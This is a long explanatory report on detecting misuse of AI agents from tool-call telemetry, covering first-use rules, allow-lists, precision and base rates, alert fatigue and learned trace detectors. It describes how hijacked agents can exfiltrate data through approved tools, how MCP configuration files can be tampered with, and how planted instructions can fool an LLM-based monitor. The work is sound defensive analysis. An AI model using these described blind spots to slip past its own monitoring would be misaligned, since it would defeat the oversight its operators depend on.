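| Grouping key | Occur once in 14 days | New a day | What the rule would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 14 | 1 | an agent's first use of a tool that any other agent has used |
| Type of agent and tool | 70 | 5 | first use of a tool that a similar agent has used |
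| Agent and tool | 400 | 29 | a familiar tool sending data to a stranger |
| Agent, tool and destination | 14,000 | 1,000 | harm done at a familiar destination |

The last key would catch the shell command that sends a password file to an unknown server, provided the log includes arguments. But at five minutes each, 1,000 rows would take 83 hours a day to check. The preview of Elastic's documentation warns against fields whose values are nearly all unique, such as event IDs, and full web addresses are almost as bad. The company could use only the domain of a web address or email recipient. It could also apply the longer key only to the few tools that send data out.

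Some fields must be parsed before a rule can use them. Claude Code's log lists every tool on a user-configured MCP server as "mcp_tool" and puts the real names in another field, as a string of JSON text. Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* describes how Elastic's security team splits up that string. A rule on agent, MCP server and tool would then use all three fields that Elastic allows, so the team could add a destination only by merging two of them into one.

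### Why the estimate can be far too low

The Good-Turing formula assumes that each call is drawn independently from the same distribution. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that under this assumption the formula's bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of calls, so the bias is negligible for 2.7 million calls. Tool calls violate the assumption in two ways.

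Calls come in bursts, so counting single calls makes the estimate too low. An agent that needs a new tool may call it ten times in one session and never again. That pair does not count towards N₁, even though it is as much a one-off as a pair with a single call. Counting sessions instead of calls fixes this. Suppose 400 pairs occur once and another 600 occur several times but only within one session. Then 1,000 pairs appear in just one session, and the estimate rises from 400 / 14, or 29 a day, to 1,000 / 14, or 71 a day.

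The other problem is that a change to the tools can produce many flags at once. Suppose the company connects all 200 agents to a new MCP server with five tools. That creates 1,000 possible new agent-tool pairs, and if the agents try them all on the first day, the analyst gets 1,000 rows on top of the usual 29. The previous 14 days of data could not have predicted them. A software release that renames tools has the same effect.

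Such changes are probably common. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* reports on two months of logs in 2026 from the coding agents of nearly 900 of its staff. The agents used more than 300 MCP servers, and 86% of those servers had only one or two users. Elastic did not know about this long tail until it collected the logs. The 86% figure cannot be used as N₁, because a server with only one user may still be used every day. But it does suggest that staff connect servers without asking anyone, so the security team cannot count on a warning before the alerts arrive.

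A company should therefore treat N₁ / 14 as the workload in a quiet week. Replaying the rule over a fortnight that contains a release will give a better estimate for a busy week.

### Ways to reduce the alerts

KQL Search's page suggests suppressing alerts while a company introduces new agents. This avoids an alert for every tool a new agent calls for the first time, but an agent that runs 100 sessions a day would complete 1,400 sessions without these alerts during a 14-day learning period, and any harmful behaviour in them would become part of its baseline. The baseline would also be incomplete, because a tool that the agent needs on average once every ten days has a 25% chance of not being used in 14 days.

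A better method, similar to Forrest and colleagues' use of artificial messages, is for the company to run a new agent through test tasks before releasing it and use the tools it calls as its first baseline. The rule can then start on the agent's first working day. Test tasks will not cover everything, but an alert on a tool that none of them needed is worth reading.

Comparing agents with similar ones also helps when an agent is new. If 30 support agents already use the refund tool, the 31st can use it without an alert. In the table above, this reduces 29 new pairs a day to five. The reduction depends on how well the agents are grouped, and the rule misses one important case. If an attacker hijacks an agent that has permission to give refunds but whose job has never included them, its refunds raise no alert because its peers give refunds all day.

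An agent's declared tool list is usually more informative than a comparison with its peers. Exabeam supports Praxen, an open-source project in which a company records each agent's role, tools and permissions and checks them before the agent runs. Elastic gives the example of a rule that fires when an MCP server not on an approved list connects. The first use of an unlisted tool needs an explanation at once, whereas a listed tool may simply have gone unused for the past fortnight.

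An agent may have 40 declared tools and use only eight. Somebody who manipulates it can make it call any of the other 32, all of them approved. If the company ignores every first use of a declared tool, it will miss this attack.

The list itself can also change. On a developer's machine, MCP servers are often entries in a configuration file, and an attacker can add their own. Elastic's rule *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* fires when an unusual program modifies such a file, so the alert can come before the agent has called the new tool. The company should keep its approved list where neither the agent nor its user can edit it, so that an attacker can't use their access to add the server there too.

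A record of planned changes can explain a surge in new agent-tool pairs after a release. If the record shows that 200 agents will each get five new tools on Tuesday, the company can suppress alerts for those 1,000 pairs. Switching the rule off for all of Tuesday would be simpler but would hide any other new pairs that appeared that day.

Finally, the company can alert only on tools that write, send or execute, so that analysts don't have to review the first use of a harmless read-only tool. OpenTelemetry's tool type does not make this distinction, so somebody has to label the tools by hand, and some are hard to label. WebFetch reads pages, but an agent can put stolen data into the web address it requests. Reading the payroll database changes no data, but the read itself may be the violation. The shell can write, send and execute, but a coding agent uses it from its first day, so a first-time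 rule on it would be useless.

The declared list and these labels work well together. Undeclared tools should always raise an alert, and so should the first use of a declared tool that can write, send, execute or read something confidential. Other first uses can stay in the log for later investigation. If four of the 29 daily pairs were undeclared and eight of the other 25 involved a tool with one of those capabilities, the analyst would have 12 alerts to check each day.

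### When an allow-list works better

Once a company has a reliable list of the tools an agent should use, it may as well block all others. An allow-list doesn't depend on call history, so it has no cold start and gives an attacker no history to contaminate. It treats a tool used every 20 days the same as one used every hour, and it works even if telemetry arrives late or sampling drops a trace. An invoice agent that needs five tools should have an allow-list of five or, better still, be connected only to those five.

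CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) describes a program that intercepts each tool call a coding agent makes and checks it against the company's rules. Depending on the rules, the program allows the call, denies it or prompts the user. The rules can refer to the command or file path as well as the tool's name, so they can stop an agent from reading a password file while letting it read other files. CNCF recommends starting in a monitoring mode that only records what the rules would have done, then correcting the rules before turning on blocking.

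Blocking calls can disrupt work when the company does not know what an agent will need. Elastic's security team could have blocked calls through the same scripts that logged its staff's agents, but it approved everything at first because it thought developers would uninstall anything that slowed them down. Coding agents need a long list of commands and websites, and the list changes weekly. A first-time rule makes more sense for them than blocking, because a false alert takes an analyst a few minutes to review and does not stop the developer's work.

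Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* (2025) raises an alert when an AI tool on a Mac connects to a domain for the first time. It skips dozens of permitted domains, including those of GitHub, Amazon's cloud services and Cloudflare's storage, so that ordinary updates and downloads do not raise alerts. But anyone can open a GitHub account or rent storage from Amazon, and the rule would also miss an agent sending data to an attacker's account there. A company could replace these broad entries with the addresses of its own storage and repositories wherever the log has enough detail to tell them apart.

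## Why most alerts are false

After the pruning described above, the company's analyst still has 12 first-time alerts to check each day. The number that point to real harm depends on both the rule and how much harm there is in the fleet.

### Calculating precision

Suppose a fleet runs 20,000 sessions a day, one of which is harmful, and a rule catches 90% of harmful sessions and flags 1% of harmless ones. On average, the rule flags 0.9 harmful sessions and about 200 harmless ones a day, so its precision is 0.9 / 200.9, or 0.45%. An analyst would have to open about 223 alerts to find one harmful session.

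The same calculation works for any rule. Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate (the share of harmful cases that the rule flags) and f the false-positive rate. Out of N sessions, bN are harmful and the rule flags d × bN of them. It also flags f × (1 − b)N harmless ones. Dividing the harmful flagged sessions by all flagged sessions cancels the N:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

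True and false alerts are equally common when b × d equals (1 − b) × f. For the fleet, this happens at a false-positive rate of about 0.0045%, or one false alert per 22,000 harmless sessions.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 0.45% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.01% | 2 | 31% |
| 0.0045% | 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 0.2 | 82% |

Catching more of the harmful sessions barely improves precision. If the rule caught all of them and still flagged 1% of harmless sessions, precision would rise only from 0.45% to 0.50%.

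An alert from this rule is still informative. A harmful session is 90 times as likely to trigger it as a harmless one, so an alert multiplies the odds of harm by 90, just as each refusal multiplied them by 6 in the sequential test. The odds remain low after an alert because they start at only one to 19,999.

Those starting odds are also the figure a company is least likely to know. If 100 of the 20,000 sessions were harmful, the same rule would have a precision of 31%. If one session every ten days were harmful, precision would be 0.045%. Reviewing alerts does not quickly establish the precision. A team that opens all 200 of a day's alerts and finds nothing harmful can conclude only that precision is probably below about 1.5%.

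*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this argument to computer security. Its example is a small site that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving ten records. With one false alarm per 100,000 records, a detector that caught every intrusive record would have a precision of only 66%, and one that caught 70% of them would have 58%. At 100 false alarms a day, precision would be about 2%.

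Axelsson doubted that detectors could achieve a rate of one false alarm in 100,000 while still catching at least half of intrusions. He also thought that if precision was low, a security officer would soon learn to ignore every alarm, even with time to check them all. In a footnote, he repeated old advice from security circles that the best time to get round an electronic alarm is during the day, when staff are used to false alarms. His base rates, like the fleet's, were assumptions, and he called for measurements to replace them.

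### Why test results look so much better

Detectors often have far higher precision in published tests than in deployment, largely because attacks make up a far larger share of the test cases. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' traces. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

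They then tested detectors themselves. One of them gave a randomly chosen attacked run a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless run 88% of the time, which sounds good. At the threshold they set, it caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of harmless runs. The formula gives these precisions:

| Share of runs attacked | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test data | 80% |
| 2% | 7.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% |
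| 0.005%, as in the fleet | 0.02% |

In the fleet, this detector would produce about 3,840 false alerts a day. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 for detecting agents that fail at their tasks, but 87% of the test runs were failures. The paper warns that most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates.

A detector's false alarm rate also depends on which harmless runs it is tested on. Abbasi and colleagues' detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. When 2% of runs were attacks, its precision was 11.7% if the rest were ordinary runs and 3.9% if they were hard negatives. A company whose agents do a lot of security testing should expect precision closer to 3.9%.

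A detector that raises no false alerts in testing may still raise them in use. Another of their detectors, which reads the full text of each run, flagged none of 825 harmless test runs. With a sample that small, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%, or 80 false alerts a day in the fleet.

A false-positive rate also means little without its unit, such as per call or per session. If a rule flags 1% of harmless tool calls, and the flags are independent, it has a 1 − 0.99⁹·⁶, or about 9%, chance of flagging a harmless session of 9.6 calls at least once. The fleet would then have about 1,800 falsely flagged sessions a day instead of 200. To keep the rate at 1% per session, the company would need a rate of about 0.1% per call.

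False flags tend to cluster, so fewer episodes contain one than the per-call rate would suggest. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector for calls in which an agent leaks information, with a nominal false-flag rate of 5% per call. If the flags had been independent, 69% of the episodes would have had at least one, but 59% did. Some teams could handle that workload if each flag sent one call to a reviewer, but the agent would be unusable if each flag stopped it.

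### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

Published reviews of real agent alerts are rare. Snowflake, which sells a platform for storing and analysing companies' data, ran a detector over a snapshot of internal data. The detector looks mainly for people who use agents for cyber misuse. Reviewers examined 610 sessions that it had flagged, checking the original requests, the agents' actions, any evidence of authorisation and the outcomes:

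| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needed more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

If every unresolved session turned out to be harmful, the confirmed share would rise to 49 out of 610, or 8.0%. Some of the 21 confirmed sessions did no damage because a control blocked the attempt.

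The 3.4% is an estimate of precision at one company, under what Snowflake calls a conservative review. We cannot calculate a false-positive rate from it, because Snowflake does not report how many sessions the detector left unflagged. The 561 authorised sessions would be 5.6% of 10,000 harmless sessions but only 0.056% of a million. The detection rate is also unknown, because nobody reports how many harmful sessions the detector missed. It caught 95% of them if there were 22 in all, but only 10% if there were 210.

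Snowflake says that the results do not represent accuracy in production, and they may not carry over to other companies. Snowflake's engineers and security staff check permissions, troubleshoot systems and analyse telemetry, and individual steps in this work can look like an intruder's. A company whose agents only pay invoices would have less of this work, and probably less misuse too.

### An alert rate is not a harm rate

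Codenotary, which sells the agent-monitoring product AgentMon, announced in June 2026 that AgentMon was covering more than three million interactions a day. About 7% of them triggered a detection, which Codenotary describes as roughly 210,000 "potentially unsafe or non-compliant AI events daily".

The 7% is an alert rate, the share of all interactions that set off some rule. In the fleet example, the rule flags 1% of sessions while 0.005% are harmful, so the alert rate is about 200 times the harm rate. Codenotary does not report how many of its detections anyone reviewed or how many of those turned out to be harmful. Its detections include exposed passwords and attempts to plant instructions, but also runaway tasks, heavy token use and abnormal retries. An agent that keeps calling a slow server could add to the total without doing any harm.

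*Codenotary launches AgentMon 3 for AI agent security* (Salivio, 2026) reports that by July the company claimed more than five million interactions a day. More customers mean more detections even if no agent behaves any worse. The 7% rate still gives a sense of the workload. If an interaction is roughly a tool call, the same rate in the fleet would produce 13,440 alerts a day, and checking them at five minutes each would take 1,120 hours.

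### How many alerts a team can read

Independent measurements of alert load come mostly from ordinary networks. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) covers a week of alerts from one company's network, including a simulated attack. Six rules in one of several security systems in use produced 15,060 alerts, or about 2,150 a day. Reviewing the week's alerts at five minutes each would take 31 people working full time for a week.

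The most detailed measurement comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, in which Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at a supercomputing centre in Illinois. The centre's nine-person security team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, although a router handled some of them automatically from 2020. About 0.01% of the 115 million alerts were connected to a successful attack.

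Even that 0.01% overstates how many separate attacks the alerts revealed. An intruder who took over one server in November 2021 set off 1,069 alerts by trying to log in to other machines. Four of the 11 successful attacks in the period could not have been found from the alerts at all. The centre has an unusually open network, so these figures may not be typical. They now appear in other research on alert fatigue, which can make a measurement from one site look better supported than it is.

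*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) breaks alert fatigue down into the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that nobody decides on, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Unread alerts reduce the detection rate. Suppose the fleet's analysts can read only 50 of the rule's 201 daily alerts and pick them at random. The rule flags 90% of harmful sessions, but the team finds only 22%. A stricter rule that flagged 60% of harmful sessions and 0.1% of harmless ones would produce about 21 alerts a day, so the team could read them all and find 60% of harmful sessions.

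The evidence on agents comes mostly from surveys. Abnormal AI asked 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees about detecting unusual behaviour. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports that nearly half said their organisations were not at all effective at setting and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five said they were very or extremely effective. IT Brew reports that 43.6% had difficulty defining normal agent behaviour, which may be the same result in different words.

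Respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to expanding baselines. Just over half said it typically took at least four hours after detecting an anomaly to finish the investigation and repair. This covers all anomalies, not only those involving agents. It is also elapsed time rather than working time, so multiplying four hours by 200 alerts would exaggerate the work.

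Abnormal AI sells behavioural security software, so it gains if companies think they need help with baselines. The survey answers are also hard to reconcile. About 72% of respondents thought they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human accounts than from people, yet only about half had baselines for agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins. These are opinions about performance that nobody checked against actual alerts.

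### Wrong alerts and permitted activity

A team that wants fewer false positives needs to know which kind it has. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), based on interviews with 21 people from seven security teams, found that analysts distinguish two kinds. Sometimes an alert is wrong because the event it describes never took place. More often the event took place but the organisation had a legitimate reason for it, which the analysts called a "benign trigger". At the supercomputing centre, benign triggers made up 49% of the alerts, and failed attacks another 27%.

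If the company's refusal rule counts the client and server spans of an MCP call separately, three refusals are enough to trigger a false alert, and the company should fix the query. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites research suggesting that overly broad rules cause analysts a lot of unnecessary work.

A security tester might have an agent request five forbidden tools to check that the settings block them. The resulting alert is correct, but an intruder's agent could leave the same five refusals, so any change to the query that excluded the test would exclude the intrusion too. The fix is to give the analyst or the rule a record of approved work, which would show that somebody had approved the test.

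A third case is the 03:12 agent's repeated attempts to fetch the supplier's status page. The alert is correct and nobody has approved the requests, but they are probably harmless. The company could allow that page in the agent's settings or tell the agent to stop requesting it. Either would remove the cause of the alert without changing the rule.

| What the analyst finds | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
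| The event did not happen as described | one refusal counted twice | correct the query or the fields |
| The event happened, with approval | a planned security test | connect the alert to a record of the approval |
| The event happened, without approval but harmlessly | repeated requests for a blocked status page | change the agent's settings or instructions |
| A harmful attempt failed | a planted instruction to contact a blocked site | keep the rule and find the source of the instruction |

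Approval has to come from a source the agent cannot write to, because a message in the session saying that the security team has authorised everything may itself be the planted instruction. The approval should also name the task and the period it covers, since someone using a tester's stolen credential would still appear to be an authorised tester. Snowflake drew a similar lesson from its 561 authorised sessions and plans to show reviewers the ownership, authorisation, requested scope and effect before an alert is escalated.

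If approved work caused 180 of the fleet's 200 daily false alerts, and the company could recognise all of it, 20 false alerts would remain and precision would rise to 4.3%. This is the same improvement as cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth, without making the rule any less sensitive. To tell how many of the 200 alerts it could remove this way, the company needs analysts to label approved work and wrong alerts separately instead of closing both as "false positive".

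Teams often add an exception instead. Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, followed nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force three years later. An exception is quick to add and usually sensible at the time, but removing it means finding out why somebody added it and whether the reason still applies, and nobody is responsible for doing that.

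Some of these exceptions are easy to abuse. An unprivileged program could satisfy 64.1% of those based on a file path by choosing the right file name. Exceptions based on the agent's name have the same weakness, because whoever controls the agent's process can change the name in its telemetry. An exception for the security tester would be safer if it required a credential issued for the test and expired when the test ended.

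## What learned detectors gain from tool-call content

An agent that reads a file and then sends an email may be delivering a weekly report or passing customer data to a stranger. The tool names and the number of calls are the same in both cases. Researchers have therefore trained detectors on the content of tool calls, meaning the arguments an agent sends and the responses it gets back. These detectors learn from example sessions what an attack or a fault looks like, then score each new session. The security team sets a threshold and gets an alert for every session that scores above it.

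### How to read an AUROC

Many of these studies report an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose three attacked sessions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four harmless ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The attacked session scores higher in nine of the 12 possible pairs of an attacked and a harmless session, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. Random scores would give about 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

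The base rate does not affect the AUROC. If the company added a million harmless sessions with the same distribution of scores, the AUROC would stay at 0.75, but the number of false alerts would rise. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reports an AUROC of 0.787 for its best single signal of task failure. At a threshold that flags 10% of successful runs, the paper's detector would have a precision of 25% if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did.

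An AUROC also averages over every threshold, including those that raise too many false alarms for any team to use. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested a monitor on 1,882 agent runs from another project. The AUROC was 0.745, but with false alarms limited to 5%, the monitor caught only 4.8% of the failures. Flagging 5% of all runs at random would have done as well. Failed runs generally scored higher than healthy ones, which is enough for a decent AUROC, but they were no more common among the highest-scoring runs, which trigger the alerts, than among runs overall.

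### Tool names and sizes against text

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compares detectors trained with and without tool-call content on the same sessions. Most of the results come from RAS-Eval, a public data set in which agents carry out 80 tasks with calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. It contains 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. The attacks change a tool's arguments (7.2% of attacked sessions), its response (11.1%) or both (81.9%).

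Zavrak turned each session into a graph with one node per tool call. Some links join consecutive calls. Others join a call to any later call whose arguments repeat text from the start of its response, so an agent that reads a customer file and pastes its first line into an email would create a link between read_file and send_email. Each node had one of two descriptions:

- Metadata: the tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of the arguments, which is a number that changes when the arguments change but does not show what they mean.
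- Content: two text embeddings, one for the arguments and one for the response. An embedding is a list of numbers, 384 in this case, that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

| Description | Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | neural network that uses the graph | 0.640 |
| Content | three neural networks that use the graph | 0.891 to 0.917 |
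| Content | neural network without the graph | 0.896 |
| Content | logistic regression without the graph | 0.917 |
| Content | two ensembles of decision trees without the graph | 0.974 and 0.975 |

The metadata score is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.106 over three repetitions, so the true figure could be close to chance or as high as 0.75. But the gap between it and the content scores is still large. The graph contributed little, since the decision trees did best with only the average and maximum of each session's embeddings.

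Even at 0.975, the detector would raise too many false alerts to be practical for alerting. The better of the two tree ensembles caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and flagged 7.1% of harmless ones. At those rates, the invented fleet would produce about 1,420 false alerts a day, with a precision of 0.07%.

### Random splits reward memory

Zavrak trained detectors on some of the RAS-Eval sessions and tested them on the rest. The metadata detector scored 0.898 when the sessions were split at random, but 0.640 when no task appeared in both the training and test sets, a drop of 25.8 percentage points. The same network with tool-call content dropped by 10.1 points, from 0.992 to 0.891.

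The random split helps a detector because each task needs its own set of tools, so the detector can recognise the task from the tool names. Suppose 95 of 100 training sessions that set an alarm and then list all alarms were attacked. The detector can give a high score to every session with those two calls, and it will usually be right if the test set contains more sessions of the same task. But it has learned nothing about attacks, so this pattern won't help at a company whose agents do different work.

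One detector has an extreme form of this problem. It counts how often an agent calls each tool that appeared in the training data, so every session that uses only new tools becomes the same row of zeros. Abbasi and colleagues, who built it, also tried features that do not name tools, such as session length and the share of calls that write something.

A high score from a random split therefore needs checking before anyone relies on it. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for anomalies in multi-agent systems, randomly assigns 80% of actions to the training set and the rest to the test set. Unless the split keeps each run's actions together, a detector can be trained on some actions from a run and tested on others from the same run.

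### What this implies for rules on names and counts

Rules based on tool names and call counts miss harmful use of a familiar tool, such as a nightly shell command that now copies a password file. Zavrak's result suggests that a more sophisticated model using the same few fields would not help much either.

However, the comparison was bound to favour content because RAS-Eval's attacks consist of changed arguments and responses. A thief who copies a whole catalogue or an agent that tries one forbidden tool after another leaves more evidence in the call counts. Zavrak's metadata also left out times, refusals and the agent's past behaviour, which rate-based triggers and first-time rules use. The 0.64 is therefore weak evidence of how well those rules would catch an agent that is probing.

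Detectors that use tool-call content can still miss attacks that change only the arguments. In one test, a network given this content caught 87% of the attacks that changed both arguments and responses, but only 21 of 57 (37%) of those that changed the arguments alone. A different file path in an otherwise identical request barely changes the embedding. A list of permitted paths might catch more of these attacks, because a single changed character breaks an exact match.

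Scores were also much lower on ATBench, a second data set with 502 harmless and 497 attacked sessions. The tree ensembles and simpler classifiers scored 0.73 to 0.78 on it using tool-call content. ATBench has 2,084 tools, compared with 34 in RAS-Eval, and its typical session has two or three calls, which gives a detector less text to work with.

Detectors that read responses may partly succeed on RAS-Eval by recognising one model's style rather than the attacks. Eight language models produced the harmless sessions, but every attack targeted just one of them, GLM-4-Flash. Zavrak found that a classifier using only metadata could not pick out GLM-4-Flash's sessions among the harmless ones, but the text could still have a recognisable style. Training and testing on GLM-4-Flash sessions alone would remove the doubt, but RAS-Eval has too few harmless ones.

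Zavrak's detector also needs the complete session, so it scores the agent that emailed customer data only after the email has been sent. It can help an investigator choose which finished sessions to read, but it cannot stop a session in progress.

### The model that flagged 10 of 15 harmless workflows

A language model can read a trace and generate an explanation for its verdict, which embeddings alone do not provide. Del Rosario (2025), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, trained an eight-billion-parameter security model to analyse traces in this way. The training set had 80,851 examples, including 35,026 synthetic OpenTelemetry traces generated by another language model. Two short rounds of further training added 141 examples. The model's accuracy on 70 multiple-choice security questions rose from 43% to 74%.

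Del Rosario then gave the model 30 traces, half of them attacks, and asked it to call each one benign, suspicious or malicious:

| Trace | Called benign | Called suspicious | Called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 harmless | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 15 attacks | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The model classified none of the traces as benign. It classified one harmless trace, in which an agent queried a database, produced a PDF and emailed the report, as malicious data theft. It also labelled an ordinary software build and deployment "privilege escalation", but rated an agent that read a password file and sent a request to attacker.com as only suspicious. Nine of the 19 traces it classified as malicious were attacks, a precision of 47%, compared with 50% if it had classified all 30 traces as malicious.

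The 66.7% false-positive rate that later work repeats comes from those 15 harmless traces, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. Zavrak's paper cites the figure alongside the 35,000 artificial traces used for training, which could lead a reader to think the rate was measured on thousands of cases.

Del Rosario blames a shortage of harmless workflows in the training set, about 90% of which reportedly concerns attacks. On this explanation, the model learned to treat any series of steps as a threat. The 90% figure is an estimate and seems too high given the paper's list of sources, since 14,928 examples, or 18% of the total, come from general collections about answer quality. But these examples would not have taught the model what a normal workflow looks like, so the explanation may still be right.

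Instructions did not fix the problem. Del Rosario told the model that most business workflows are harmless, listed signs of harmless and malicious ones, and added two worked examples, including a harmless report sent by email, but the totals stayed exactly the same. Del Rosario takes this as proof that the training data caused the problem, but a small model that reads traces badly could have produced the same result. Retraining on equal numbers of harmless and malicious traces would test Del Rosario's explanation, but the paper only proposes doing so.

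### Attacks and ordinary faults need different evidence

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, sorts studies of anomalous agents by whether they target execution failures, safety risks or both. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, look for attacks and other planted anomalies. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, look for agents that go wrong without being attacked, as do Dubey and Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*.

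| Work | Design | Main number | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | learns the usual order of tools, then has a language model check the content | F1 of 0.97 and 0.93 for two agents | attacks and planted anomalies |
| Pathak and colleagues | 16 features of a finished trace | accuracy of up to 98% | ordinary faults |
| Dubey | scores each step as it happens, after training on healthy runs | AUROC of 0.745 on outside data, with 4.8% of failures caught | ordinary faults, mostly injected |
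| Zhao and colleagues | compares detectors on partial and finished traces | no AUROC above 0.67 on customer-service runs | ordinary faults |
| *Structural Baselines* | measures distance from successful runs | AUROC of 0.787 for the model's internal states and 0.551 for text | ordinary faults |

Pathak and colleagues report 98%, compared with Zavrak's 0.64, even though their most important features were counts of steps, tools and agents. Such counts can reveal an agent stuck in a loop, because it makes more calls, but a swapped argument doesn't change them. The labels also favour counting. Pathak and colleagues labelled a trace anomalous if any tool or agent ran more than once, so the step count partly reproduces the label, and even an agent that opens two files counts as anomalous. The anomalies their best detector missed were mostly short runs that followed the wrong path without looping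 or producing an error.

Liu and colleagues check both the order and the content of tool calls. Their system splits normal runs into short sequences of tools, much as Forrest and colleagues did with system calls, and a language model summarises when each sequence is appropriate. For a clinic's agent, one condition is that patients with knee or arm pain go to the orthopaedics department. A new run's sequences must have occurred before, and its content must fit their conditions. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would pass the check on order but fail the check on content.

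F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, so it depends on how common anomalies are in the test. The clinic F1 of 0.97 fits a test with 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs in which the system wrongly flagged about ten of the normal runs. That is a false-positive rate of 3.3%, or about 670 false alerts a day in the fleet. In an exercise at a technology company, the system caught 132 of 140 planted changes to the agent's sequence of actions, but the paper does not report how many false alarms it raised.

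The learned order also never loses relations between tools, because new data can only add them. If a harmful run gets into the training data, its sequence stays acceptable until somebody rebuilds the model.

Dubey's live monitor learns from healthy runs to predict the telemetry of the next step, and raises an alarm when its accumulated prediction errors cross a limit. It caught between 48% and 100% of injected loops, depending on the agent and data set, but at most 20% of the cases in which a tool returned the wrong document. Adding nine features, including comparisons of a tool's result with the request, raised detection of corrupted content from 28% to 59%.

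Such a monitor needs retraining whenever the agent changes. Dubey trained one on runs with one language model and applied it to another model doing the same tasks. The AUROC was 0.527, barely above chance, and the monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs. Retraining on the new model's runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. A company that upgrades its agents' model every few months would have to collect new healthy runs each time.

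Some scores also make early warning look easier than it is. On coding tasks, Zhao and colleagues found that a detector using the structure of the first quarter of a run scored 0.742, against 0.629 for a simple model of the run's size. A more flexible model using only size scored 0.794, and adding structure to it improved almost nothing. Failed runs in this data were shorter, and a run's full length can be calculated from the size of its first quarter, since ten steps means a 40-step run. A live monitor could not know the full length while the run was still in progress.

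Text does not help with every fault. In *Structural Baselines*, customer-service agents often gave up politely, and an embedding of the conversation separated these runs from successful ones little better than chance. In a related test, the text-based score fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different language model played the customer. The agent model's internal states worked better, but a company can read them only if it runs the model itself.

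Sometimes a simple check of the content beats a learned detector. Dubey wrote one check that recalculates an agent's stated total from the results its tools returned, and another that confirms the agent made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures and flagged none of 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and flagged 11 of the healthy runs. Dubey designed the checks after seeing those failures, so a later set of 120 runs is a fairer test. There, the checks caught 93% of failures and again raised no false alarms. The checks work only where a task has an answer that software can recalculate.

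### What content costs

OpenTelemetry's conventions leave content capture off by default, and privacy is the main reason to hesitate before turning it on. Zhao and colleagues found some authors' contact details even in the public descriptions they collected of 1,187 agent configurations. The researchers removed the descriptions from the released records, but anyone can still find them in earlier versions of the repository. A company's tool responses could contain payroll records and customers' messages, which would be copied into the SIEM, its backups and any exported training set.

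Storage is a smaller obstacle. Zavrak's detector reads at most 512 characters of arguments and 512 of response per call. For the fleet's 192,000 daily calls, that is at most 197 megabytes of plain text a day, compared with 47 for the short records suggested earlier. Storing the embeddings instead would take about 590 megabytes a day at four bytes per number, and they may not be anonymous, since their purpose is to preserve meaning. The 512-character limit saves space, but the detector never reads an instruction planted further down a long web page.

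A gateway could compute the score as each call passes through and then discard the text. This would keep most content out of the SIEM, but the analyst would have no way to find out what caused a high score. A compromise would be to delete the text after a few days unless the session was flagged.

Tool-call content from outside the company can also include text that an attacker wrote to influence the detector. A language model that judges the session might obey a planted instruction to call it harmless, and commercial products that have a model review sessions carry the same risk. A decision tree cannot follow instructions, but an attacker can still try to make harmful text resemble ordinary text.

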